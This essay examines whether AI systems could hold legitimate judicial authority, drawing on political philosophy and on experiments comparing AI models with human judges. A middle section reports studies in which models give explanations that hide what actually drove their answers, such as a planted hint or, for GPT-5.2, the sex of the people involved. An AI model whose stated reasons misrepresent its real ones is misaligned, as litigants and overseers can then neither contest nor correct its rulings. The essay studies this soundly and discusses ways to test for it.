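The tenant already had reasons of her own before the hearing. She had promised to pay the rent, her landlord was counting on it, and the statute protects tenants who have good cause. She is badly placed to weigh these reasons because she stands to lose her flat. If a court weighs them more reliably, she will do the right thing more often by obeying it than by following her own view. This holds even when the court is wrong, because she cannot tell its mistakes from correct rulings she dislikes. Raz can therefore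 explain why a judge's honest mistake still binds, which is difficult for anyone who looks only at the quality of each ruling. But on his account it does matter who produced a ruling, at least as a guide to how far the parties can rely on it.

Neither condition mentions human beings. In *How AI Affects the Legitimate Authority of Courts*, Follesdal applies Raz's account to AI. He asks how each use of AI changes the reliability of what courts do for people, and how the parties can be assured of that reliability. He concludes that legitimacy is more at stake when AI takes over some of the judges' discretion. The phrase "good cause" gives the tenant's judge considerable discretion.

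Raz's first condition compares obeying an authority with acting on one's own judgment, so a mediocre judge and an excellent AI could both meet it. If the AI scored higher, the legislature would have a reason to consider giving it the job. The higher score would not remove the judge's authority in the meantime, or entitle anyone to ignore her ruling because an AI disagreed.

Raz also thinks people must be able to know whether an authority meets the conditions. Placani (2021) doubts they usually can. The AI may have an advantage here, because a court could publish the AI's results on thousands of test cases, while nobody has tested the tenant's judge. The tenant would still have to trust the people who chose the cases and ran the tests.

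Under the independence condition, better judgment does not give someone authority over choices that people should make for themselves. A man might well be happier if he married the woman picked by a matchmaker with an excellent record, but the matchmaker has no authority over him, because it matters that he chooses his own wife. The condition may also explain why a better investor cannot take over the accounts of a friend who is bad with money.

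Most court cases are different because the parties cannot both decide for themselves. If a landlord and tenant disagree about who gets the flat, someone else has to decide, and it might as well be someone who gets it right. For the parties, the condition mainly protects their freedom to settle. If they agree that the tenant will pay off the arrears over a year, a court should not impose a different plan, even a better one. The condition would matter more if it applied to a whole political community, which might have reason to decide some questions itself even if an AI would decide them better. The outcome view assumes that the community has no such reason, or only a weak one.

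The title of Himma's paper states the usual objection to accounts like this one. In his own article, Raz answers milder critics, who accept much of the account but say that political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule. He considers whether consent or belonging to a community could create such a bond. An AI would have difficulty with either, because nobody has consented to it, except perhaps in arbitration, and it is not a member of the tenant's community.

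### What the experiments found

The best evidence on whether AI rulings are better comes from experiments that gave AI models the same case files as human judges. *Judge AI*, by the law professor Eric Posner and the independent researcher Shivam Saran, repeated an experiment in which the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal in a war-crimes case. The defendant was a military chief who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The question was whether he was guilty only if he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

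Spamann and Klöhn created four versions of the case by varying the precedent and the defendant. The precedent either required specific direction, which favoured reversing the conviction, or did not, which favoured upholding it. The defendant was either remorseful and had gone on to work for reconciliation, or unrepentant and had mocked the tribunal. A judge should consider the precedent, but the defendant's later conduct was legally irrelevant.

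Posner and Saran ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. GPT-4o and the judges differed most when the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, but only 40% of the judges did. Overall, a precedent that favoured reversal made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold, and the defendant's character made no statistically significant difference. The judges were about 35 points more likely to uphold an unsympathetic defendant's conviction than a sympathetic one's, and the precedent had no significant effect on them. Three of the judges wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they had chosen.

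Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions, and they had just an hour. A judge could properly decline to follow the precedent. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from summaries. When Posner and Saran later repeated the 100 runs with the same settings, 24 of the outcomes changed.

They also tried newer models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Spamann and Klöhn had also given the same case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent much more than the judges did. Every model except GPT-4.1 decided more like the students than like the judges. A few models reacted to the defendant's character, sometimes in the wrong direction. Gemini 3 Pro, which could read the full documents, followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Its rate of upholding convictions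 differed from the judges' by about 60 points on average, compared with 21 points for GPT-4o.

Few judges ever hear a war-crimes appeal, so Posner and Saran (2026) used a car accident case in *Silicon Formalism*. They repeated an experiment that Spamann and the law professor Daniel Klerman had run with 61 US federal judges. In the case, a passenger was badly injured while a friend was driving, and an earlier judge had set her damages for pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law, as presented in the case file, capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

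Half of the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. The other half placed the judge in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which person was more sympathetic, which made eight versions. Posner and Saran ran each model 25 times on each version.

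| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| The 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 got its 50% by always following South Dakota's standard and never following Wyoming's rule, as if the law of the parties' home state applied everywhere. The GPT-5 result held in a second run, in which Posner and Saran told the model it was in an experiment and asked it directly to consider sympathy. They also checked whether the case was in GPT-5's training data. GPT-5 could not identify the original study, and more than once it confidently credited the materials to the law professor Cass Sunstein.

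GPT-5's perfect score covers only eight variations on a single question, with every relevant document supplied, so it is not an error rate for a court's ordinary caseload. The judges' 52% is a share of judges, who were spread unevenly over the eight versions. If each version counts equally, the figure rises to 61%, the average of about 77% under Wyoming's rule and 45% under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one right answer, so some of the South Dakota "errors" may have been reasonable judgments. Wyoming's rule left no room for differing judgments, but nearly a quarter of the decisions there still went against it.

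In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. They gave short descriptions of cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models' decisions with those of laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced legal rules against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

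The models' decisions also varied much less than people's. Most litigants would welcome that, since the outcome of a tenant's case should not depend on which judge she gets. Katz and Zamir warn that consistency also has drawbacks. An obvious one is the shared skew that worried Re. If the models all adopted a bad reading of "good cause," courts would no longer have better readings to compare it with.

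### Following the rule or being fair

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue from their results that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like the students. The University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, quotes him asking, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

Students probably shouldn't replace judges, but the reason may have little to do with how they apply precedents. They have never run a trial, watched a witness change his story or seen a lawyer overstate a case. The experiment tested none of this, because everyone in it worked from an agreed statement of facts. Students could make poor judges and still be better than judges at applying precedents.

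Posner and Saran also make an argument that does not depend on students. According to legal realism, a long tradition in American legal thought, judges often depart from a rule when following it would be unjust or foolish, and this improves the law. The car accident case gives this some support. Only 31% of the judges applied the damages cap, although the law required it in 46% of the cases they received. Posner and Saran suspect that many of them could not bring themselves to cut a badly injured woman's compensation by two-thirds. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind. In 2019, soon after the judges took part, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap used in the case file.

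So it is unclear whether these judges were wrong or just ahead of a change in the law. But the Kansas court rejected the cap openly and gave constitutional reasons that other people could criticise, while the judges in the experiment mostly did not mention the cap's effect on the passenger. If that effect did influence them, the reasons they wrote were not the reasons they acted on. That weakens the case for human authorship, because a litigant cannot appeal against a reason the judge does not disclose.

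In some areas the law does define what "better" means. *Judge AI* describes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of bail decisions in New York, where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted this risk much better than the judges did. The researchers estimated that using it could reduce the jailing rate by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered the seriousness of the offence and public safety, which the law had excluded. Realists would say that the judges were softening a questionable statute, but defendants who were jailed as a result might disagree.

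Most statutes, including the tenant's, are less simple than that one. When a legislature allows relief for "good cause", it tells the court to look at the circumstances, so a court that ignores the hospital stay misapplies the rule. The models that Katz and Zamir tested treated law and fairness as separate instructions, but a statute like this makes fairness part of the law. The strongest models in the accident study were also the most rule-bound, so progress on such tests may not bring progress on cases like the tenant's.

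This disagreement doesn't refute the outcome view, which is only that whatever makes a ruling good is in the ruling itself. But the claim that AI rulings are better is harder to defend if nobody agrees on how to measure quality. Volokh would let his panel decide what counts as better, but judges who dislike damages caps would approve a different AI than strict rule-followers would. He accepts that evaluators have biases and says the best anyone can do is choose evaluators they trust. Under his scheme, whoever picks the panel has a large say in what the law becomes.

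Posner also told his audience that if a very close case comes down to a coin toss, he would rather a person tossed the coin, because people could then argue about the result. This is no longer an argument about quality, since the toss is equally fair whoever makes it.

### Whether an AI's reading of the law is reliable

Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They describe a reliability gap, because small changes to a question can reverse a model's answer, and an epistemic gap, because even a stable answer may measure the wrong thing. They compare the second gap to surveying cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, which would not reveal the temperature however many people took part.

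Older AI models often gave different answers to the same legal question. Posner and Saran cite a study in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 decided which side should win a series of invented disputes, and some of them gave inconsistent answers to up to half of the questions. GPT-5 reached the correct result in all 200 runs of the accident case, 25 on each version. That is only one case, and a well-documented one, but it shows that AI models need not be this inconsistent.

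The epistemic gap is harder to close. Grimmelman and colleagues say that people accept judges' opinions because they represent principled reasoning from legal sources to a conclusion. In their view, AI enthusiasts have shown only that a machine can write persuasive legal prose without doing that reasoning. They call the result "Potemkin interpretation", an impressive front with nothing behind it. Volokh says he does not mind how the machine reaches its result, but he should mind a little, even if only outcomes matter. A student who has memorised last year's answers can pass an exam that repeats the questions and still fail on a new one. Similarly, if a model reaches good results by a route unconnected to the law, a good score on the panel's ten cases is weak evidence of how it will do on others.

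Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, object even to a model that reads language perfectly. They mainly criticise Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge who suggested in a 2024 case that AI might help courts find the ordinary meaning of a word. The question was whether fitting an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Pruss and Allen use the old example of a sign that says "no vehicles in the park". Even if a model could predict exactly how many people would call a pushchair or an ambulance a vehicle, someone would still have to decide whether the rule should keep ambulances out, and that depends on what the rule is for and what would be reasonable. They see this as a choice about values that data about language cannot settle.

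This is a good argument against treating an AI's answer as a neutral fact about the law. It is weaker against an AI judge that openly weighs a rule's purposes and defends its choice, as human judges do. Pruss and Allen would then ask what gives the machine, or the text it was trained on, the right to make that choice for everyone else, and this objection would apply however good the choice was.

### The cost of keeping a judge in charge

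Suppose for now that everyone agrees on which rulings are correct, and that a court has 1,000 cases to decide. A judge working alone gets 200 of them wrong, and an AI gets 100 wrong. The court compromises and has the AI draft every ruling, outcome included, for a judge to review. She conscientiously changes whatever she thinks is mistaken. She corrects 30% of the AI's errors, which leaves 70, but she also spoils 5% of the 900 correct drafts, which adds 45. The court ends up with 115 wrong rulings.

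That is 85 fewer than the judge would have made alone, and 15 more than if she had not been involved. A judge who signed every draft unread, as in version C, would also have made 100 errors. On these figures, the outcome view implies that the lazy judge is better than the careful one.

The result depends on the figures, which are all invented. Posner and Saran compared models with judges and did not study judges who review a model's drafts. If *a* is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the judge corrects, and *s* the share of its correct drafts that she spoils, the share of wrong rulings after review is *a*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *a*)*s*. Review reduces errors only if *c* divided by *s* is greater than (1 − *a*) divided by *a*. An AI that errs in 100 cases out of 1,000 produces nine correct drafts for every wrong one, so the judge has to be more than nine times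 as likely to fix a wrong draft as to spoil a correct one. If she fixes 30% of wrong drafts and spoils 5% of correct ones, she is only six times as likely, and her review adds errors.

| AI's errors in 1,000 | Judge corrects | Judge spoils | Errors after review | Effect of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 5% | 115 | 15 more |
| 100 | 30% | 3% | 97 | 3 fewer |
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 95 | 5 fewer |
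| 200 | 30% | 5% | 180 | 20 fewer |
| 20 | 30% | 5% | 63 | 43 more |

The judge helps if she is slightly more careful about what she changes or somewhat better at spotting mistakes. She also helps if the AI is only as good as she is, because they make partly different errors. But if the AI improves and she does not, her corrections do more and more harm, because she has fewer mistakes to find and more good drafts to spoil.

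The totals don't show who suffers the errors. The 15 is the difference between the 45 people who lost because the judge overruled a correct draft and the 30 she rescued from a wrong one. The 45 could reasonably be bitter if they saw the first draft. The AI's errors may also fall more heavily on one group, such as tenants who have been in hospital, than the scattered errors of many different judges would.

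The result also depends on what counts as an error, which is disputed. In some of the 45 changes, the judge might have departed from a rule to be fair to someone, as the judges in the accident study may have done. If eight of the changes were really improvements, the AI would have made 108 errors and the reviewed rulings would contain 107, so the judge's review would have reduced errors. A court would have to decide what makes a ruling good before it could find out whether its judges were helping.

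If the figures are right, anyone who wants the judge to keep the last word has to justify 15 more wrong rulings in every 1,000, and anyone who wants her to work without AI has to justify 100. Some defenders of authorship think it is worth a certain number of errors, and they should be able to say whether 43 would be too many. Others think no one has a duty to obey the AI in version D, however rarely it errs, so for them the number of errors does not matter.

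## Democratic self-rule: citizens as the authors of the law

Anyone who thinks the tenant has no duty to obey an AI, however rarely it errs, has to explain why she has a duty to obey a judge. One of the oldest explanations starts from freedom. An eviction order forces her to act against her will, but on this view she can obey it and still be free if she and her fellow citizens in some sense wrote the law behind it.

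### Living under laws of one's own

Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), wrote that "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty". By "we" he meant the citizens, who make the laws together. Each law applies to everyone who voted on it, so nobody has to submit to another person's private will.

Rousseau thought that a people could not hand its law-making over to representatives, and that the English, who believed themselves free, were free only while they were electing a parliament. He also thought that the people as a whole could make only general rules, because when they vote on what should happen to one particular man, they are no longer setting terms for everyone, including themselves. So even in his ideal state, citizens would make the law on evictions but leave someone else to apply it to the tenant's case.

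The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1999), in *Between Facts and Norms*, adapted the idea to large societies with parliaments. People who have to obey the law must also be able to see themselves as its authors, but they need not vote on every statute as long as they can argue in public, form parties and elect a legislature that responds to their arguments. Habermas gives courts the narrower task of applying laws that this process has already justified. A court that decides by its own theory of justice treats citizens as if they needed a guardian.

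Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, gave judges a larger role. In *Law's Empire* (1986) he asks them to read the law as if a single author, the community, had written all of it to express one coherent view of justice and fairness. He compares a judge to a novelist writing the next chapter of a book that others began. The judge in the tenant's case would look for the reading of "good cause" that makes the best sense of the housing statutes, the past rulings and the principles behind them. When she finds it, she speaks for the community, and citizens can regard the ruling as their own even though a judge wrote it.

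An opponent of AI judges can use Dworkin's account, because choosing the best reading takes moral judgment, and *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* mentions doubt about whether even a very advanced AI could supply it. A defender can also use the account, because if the community is the real author, who words the next chapter matters less than whether it fits.

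### From voters to judges

Citizens do not write rulings, which is an obvious problem for the idea that they author the law. The tenant may have voted for the party that opposed the eviction statute, or not voted at all. Most judges are unelected, although many American states elect theirs. If being an author meant doing the writing, citizens would already lack self-rule in version A.

Defenders of the idea therefore rely on a chain from voters to judges. Voters elect legislators, who pass the eviction statute, and judges apply it. The same legislators make the rules for appointing judges, so the judge owes both her post and her instructions to people whom voters can remove. If the courts then read "good cause" in a way that most people dislike, the legislature can rewrite the statute. Some links are weak, since judges may serve for decades and courts in common-law countries developed much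 of the law without any statute. But opponents of AI judges can still use the chain to look for a specific link that an AI would break.

The political theorists Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari have turned the chain into a test. Under their test, a judicial decision is democratically legitimate if and only if it serves the democratic lawmaker's ends, rests on reasons that align with those ends, and makes those reasons accessible to the people subject to it. Abiri (2026) also draws on this test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*.

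They build on the philosopher Thomas Christiano's argument that people disagree about justice, make mistakes and misjudge one another's interests, so a state must treat them as equals in a way they can see. Equal votes for a legislature make this equal treatment visible, and courts get their authority mainly from carrying out what the legislature decided. A citizen who cannot see how a ruling connects to the statute cannot tell whether the court is carrying it out. The connection is clear enough in the tenant's ruling, which explains why her silence rules out "good cause".

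### The objection from statistics

Beckman and colleagues argue that decisions by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past examples, usually fail this test. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin has done wrong even if the defendant is guilty, so a decision needs the right kind of reason as well as the right result. Police may fine a driver because they measured her going over the limit, but not because she drives a sports car and sports-car drivers often speed. In their view, using a program to score a defendant's risk of reoffending is close to fining the sports-car driver, because the score measures how much he resembles people who reoffended and got caught.

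Beckman and colleagues add that such programs are opaque in several ways that make each other worse. Nobody can read a rule off the millions of numbers inside the program, specialists cannot fully explain why the method works, and companies often keep the details secret. They accept that human brains are opaque too, and that a police officer who recognises a suspect can seldom say how, but they think the combined opacity of machine learning leaves citizens much worse off than ordinary human decisions do.

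This describes a risk score well, but a language model's ruling discusses the tenant, her hospital stay and her silence, and it cites the statute. Nothing in the text treats her as a member of a statistical group. If the objection still applies, it must be because the stated reasons are not the ones that produced the outcome.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues for this and says that no improvement in AI can help. He imagines a "syntax monster" that uses patterns in existing texts to predict, word for word, what any human judge would write. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The only true answer is that certain strings of letters occur with certain frequencies in other documents, which gives Tom no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could laugh and walk away. The monster could replace an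 economist who forecasts markets, because forecasts should rest on correlations, but it could not replace a judge, who has to justify a demand.

The monster's text also contains a good legal argument, and Volokh, whose contest tests how persuasive an AI's opinions are, would accept that as enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the argument had nothing to do with the decision. Any onlooker could add a justification afterwards, and the ruling would still have been made on the wrong basis. He asks very little of human judges. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets his standard, because a rule is at least the sort of thing that can justify a demand.

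His argument depends on the claim that every AI of the current kind only ever predicts what people would say or approve. That claim fits older systems better, since developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person would have given them. More importantly, a pattern and a rule can be two descriptions of one process. Suppose a model rules against the tenant when she gives no notice and for her when she does, because its working steps apply the notice requirement. It is hard to see what else following the rule would involve. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that this is still correlation underneath. He can treat people and AI differently because he denies that human reasoning reduces to brain activity in the way a program reduces to its circuits. Someone who rejects that contrast will not find the monster troubling. Experiments can show whether the working steps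 do what they appear to do, but they would not settle this disagreement.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, known as their chain-of-thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call these steps faithful if they identify the factors that caused the answer and correctly describe how those factors led to it. They collect evidence that the steps are often unfaithful. In one experiment, researchers slipped an answer into the question, such as "the answer is C". The models usually chose that answer and wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

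In another study, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a memorised table of rough sums. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. The answer was correct, and that method justifies it, but the model had not relied on it alone. The reasons in an AI-drafted ruling could likewise support the outcome without fully describing how the model reached it, and the text would not show this. These models are no longer recent, and some researchers think that tests with planted hints exaggerate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge.

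Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested something closer to a court's work. They gave seven freely downloadable models the facts of legal disputes and told them to name the legal authority they were relying on. Then they changed the authority while keeping the facts the same. For example, if prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without his consent, a model should probably find a violation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not under Article 3, which bans torture.

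The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, but their verdicts followed it much less reliably. In the tasks built on European human rights and US Supreme Court cases, the verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the model and task. In a task built on other American rulings, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited precedent with a meaningless "Doe v. Roe", and the answer changed in at most 21.7% of cases.

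These figures look worse than they are. Two provisions can lead to the same verdict on the same facts, so an unchanged verdict may be right both times. Removing a precedent's name leaves the surrounding text, and a good lawyer might not need the name either. A contract task gives a clearer result, because Sadhu and colleagues looked separately at the twelve cases in which the correct answer differed. The models changed their answers in 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases, so in the rest they gave the same answer to two questions with opposite correct answers. But a model that misread the contract would do that too, so the test cannot distinguish dishonest reasons from bad reading. Each model was tested on only thirty cases per task, and the study did not include the strongest commercial systems.

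Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did include leading commercial models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the 18 they tested. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in a similar case. A model would decide, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explain its answer. Other models then guessed what it would say about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

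(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers guess correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the score is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from a stronger model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide. The result held for both the working steps and the explanation written for the user.

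However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer guessed wrong. In one case, a car would kill four men unless it swerved and killed four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A legislature might well adopt the stated principle, but most legislatures forbid officials to consider sex, which apparently made the difference here.

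*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's written steps tend to reflect how it reached an answer when it needed those steps to get there. It may need them to decide a complicated case with a long record. In an easy case, it may settle on an outcome early and keep writing, so its written reasoning may be less trustworthy.

The difference between real and merely good reasons matters for self-rule because it affects whether voters can correct the law. Suppose the legislature reads a hundred rulings like the tenant's, decides that they are too harsh, and amends the statute so that a hospital stay excuses late notice. The amendment will work if tenants were losing for lack of notice. But if the model was actually basing its rulings on the size of the arrears, tenants will keep losing for some other stated reason, because the voters will have changed a rule that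 was not deciding the cases.

Human judges can cause the same trouble, as some did in the war-crimes experiment. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making* points out that people often rationalise, so a judge's explanation may not give her real reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that if human judges really had no reasons, this would discredit human courts but not justify AI ones. That is true, but if the reasons human judges give are only fairly reliable and people still accept human courts, it is unfair to demand perfect reliability from a machine.

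A court can also test a machine's stated reasons, which is an advantage over a judge. It could run the tenant's case again and change only one fact, so that she writes to the landlord in the first week. If the model still evicts her, its stated reason was not the real one. This test would not work on a judge, who would remember the original hearing. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a similar check and suggests that developers could use it in training so that models' stated reasons better match their real ones. Few courts would have the staff to check every ruling, but a court service could check a sample.

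### A faithful machine and a wayward judge

If courts exist to carry out what the voters' representatives decided, an AI that keeps to the statute can look more democratic than a judge who does not. In the car accident experiment, elected legislators had passed the Kansas damages cap, and the federal judges who did not apply it were unelected. GPT-5 did not depart from the law. By this argument, the rigidity that Katz and Zamir found in AI models would make them serve voters better, even though it made them less fair.

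An algorithm can also give voters choices they did not have before. According to *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making*, the study of bail decisions in New York showed that a city could keep its jailing rate and cut crime by up to 24.7%, or keep its crime rate and jail 40.8% fewer African American defendants. While judges decide by intuition, nobody can see these options clearly enough to vote on them. The article calls the ability to see them "transparency of options" and suggests that it may matter more to a democracy than a judge's explanation of a single case.

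The same article predicts that courts run by AI would have weaker democratic standing, and that voters would blame the legislature for rulings they disliked. Legislatures would respond by writing more detailed laws that leave the AI little discretion. This would give elected representatives more power, but it could weaken self-rule, because independent courts also protect people whom the majority dislikes. Authoritarian governments prefer weak courts. A majority that can silence a minority through obedient judges no longer treats that minority's members as fellow authors of the law.

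Following a statute does not always mean following the people's law, either. The Kansas cap violated the state constitution, which is also meant to express the will of the people of Kansas. A machine that applied the cap in every case would have followed the legislature but broken a more basic rule. And when a statute uses the phrase "good cause," its instruction is incomplete, and the legislature has left somebody else to finish that part of the law.

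### Who finishes the law

In version A, the judge finishes it, and the appeal courts correct her. In version D, the model finishes it, and so to some extent does the company that trained it. Courts have some experience of this with COMPAS, an American risk score whose formula the developer kept as a trade secret. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers mostly train their models to follow policies they write themselves, such as Anthropic's "constitution" and OpenAI's "model spec". The companies often make the important choices out of public view and with little public input.

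Kolt and colleagues propose that developers use the law as a standard, because public institutions make it by procedures that people can recognise as legitimate. This would help with fraud or discrimination, where the rules are fairly clear. It would help less with "good cause" because, as Kolt and colleagues note, somebody also has to choose a method of interpretation. A model that relies mainly on a statute's words may interpret the phrase narrowly. If it relies on the statute's purpose, its answer may depend on whether the legislature wanted to prevent the eviction of a woman who has just left hospital. Judges disagree about method too, but they do it in published rulings, and a higher court can overrule them. A company could reverse its choice of method in the model's next release without anyone voting on it.

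To address this, Abiri proposes what he calls public constitutional AI. A legislature, a regulator or another body that people already recognise would adopt the rules that steer a model, publish them with reasons, and revise them by a public procedure. Panels of ordinary citizens could deliberate on difficult trade-offs, and the adopting body would have to follow their advice or explain why not. He thinks companies cannot fill this gap by imitating courts, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post. Good procedure can make a company's decisions fairer, but it doesn't justify the company making them.

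Abiri writes about perceived legitimacy, but the proposal suits the moral argument at least as well, because it would add the missing link between voters and the model. It would still leave gaps in the law, since a public rule that "the model shall interpret tenancy statutes in light of their purpose" is another general text that the model would have to apply. But the legislature could change the rule after seeing the results, as it can with a statute.

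Public rules would also need the right kind of explanation. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, argues that the usual proposals for explanation give citizens less power than they promise. Telling the tenant that she would have won if she had written within a month is useful to her, but it teaches her to obey the system and gives her no way to question the one-month rule. Publishing the model's technical details mostly helps experts, many of whom work for AI companies. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system in ordinary language, including who gains and who loses from it, by standards that the public sets through politics. Courts would still have to give reasons in each case, because a good defence of the eviction system does not tell the tenant why she has to leave.

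### What self-rule implies for versions B, C and D

Version B keeps the chain intact. A lawfully appointed judge has decided that three months of silence rules out good cause, and she has accepted the reasons as her own. The model's hidden workings matter little because it did not choose the outcome. The model's maker may have some influence on phrases that other courts later cite, and appeal courts have reason to watch for this because their wording counts most. The worry is modest, and a judge can remove most of it by rewriting the sentence that defines "good cause".

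Version C breaks the chain in the worst place. The legislature gave the power to decide to a judge, and she passed it to a system that no public body had chosen for the purpose. Her signature hides this from voters and from the legislators who could stop it. Even if the AI applied the statute perfectly, the chain is still broken, because nobody was in a position to know that it had.

Version D has a stronger democratic claim than C, even though C carries a human signature, because a legislature has openly decided to let an AI rule on evictions and the next legislature can repeal that decision. Beckman and colleagues would allow machine learning in public decisions if the choice to introduce it is public and reasoned, and if the bodies that hear appeals do not use it. A democracy would also need public rules for how the model interprets phrases like "good cause", and regular tests of whether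 its stated reasons determine its rulings. Without these rules and tests, D leaves an unelected company to finish the law. If they were in place, the tenant could not complain that the ruling lacked a connection to voters, though she could still ask whether a machine can decide in her fellow citizens' name.

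## Deciding in the public's name, and being judged by an equal

Whether a machine can decide in the name of the tenant's fellow citizens is a question about who decides, so it would remain open even if the ruling followed perfectly from the statute. The legal philosopher Alon Harel has argued, with Gadi Perl and with Avihay Dorfman, that some decisions must come from officials who take up the public's point of view, and that an algorithm cannot do this. Other philosophers start from equality and ask whether obeying a ruling puts the tenant beneath whoever made it.

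### From private prisons to AI judges

Dorfman and Harel developed their view in a debate about private prisons. In 2009 the Israeli Supreme Court struck down a law that allowed a company to run one. Alexander Volokh (2026) writes in *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* that the court objected to the company's economic motives, and would have objected even if the company treated inmates exactly as the state did. (The Volokh who proposed the contest between judges and machines is a different law professor.) This is much like comparing versions A and D, where the tenant gets the same ruling and only its source changes.

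Motive is a poor basis for objecting to privatization, because a prison company may employ people who care about the job and a state prison may employ people who care only about their pay. Dorfman and Harel, in *The Case Against Privatization*, object on different grounds, which also apply to non-profit contractors. They argue that a private guard can do exactly what the state orders without his acts becoming acts of the state. Punishment should condemn a crime, and in their view only the state can do that, so a contractor who locks up a thief confines him but does not punish him. They argue similarly that mercenaries can fight the state's enemies without fighting for the public good.

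This argument draws on a theory of political authority that Dorfman and Harel set out in *A Public Conception of Political Authority*, the first chapter of their book *Reclaiming the Public*. They distinguish deciding *for* people from deciding *in their name*. A lifeguard who forbids a swimmer to dive into shallow water decides for him, in his interest. They also give the example of the Israelites in the Book of Exodus, who promise to obey God's rules, on the traditional reading before they have heard them. The people have consented, the rules may be just, and each person may have had an equal say, but Dorfman and Harel still call the system tyrannical because the rules do not come from the Israelites' own perspective.

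They think a state avoids this when its officials defer to the citizens, reasoning from the citizens' general outlook instead of their own. The decisions then belong to the citizens, who ought to take some responsibility for them. Officials have to interpret that outlook, which does not require an opinion poll, and a faithful interpretation may lead to a decision that most citizens would not have chosen.

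This kind of deference takes more than good intentions, because the state's instructions, such as "good cause", usually leave a lot open, and officials have no ready-made public perspective to look up. Dorfman and Harel therefore require officials to belong to a community of practice, a group that works out together what the public interest demands. The practice must also stay open to politicians, who can guide it and change its norms. Someone outside any such practice might still do the job well by following her own judgment, which Dorfman and Harel call fidelity by reason, as opposed to fidelity by deference. If a wise stranger decided the tenant's case, even very well, the decision would be the stranger's and not the public's.

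In *Why Not Artificial Intelligence?*, Dorfman and Harel (2024) apply the theory to algorithms. They argue that a decision made in the public's name must be open to public debate, which requires it to be transparent and to let citizens take part and challenge it. They think AI algorithms often fail these conditions for structural reasons that later versions of the technology will not remove. They also argue that extensive use of AI would distance the public from its own decisions, whatever the quality of the results.

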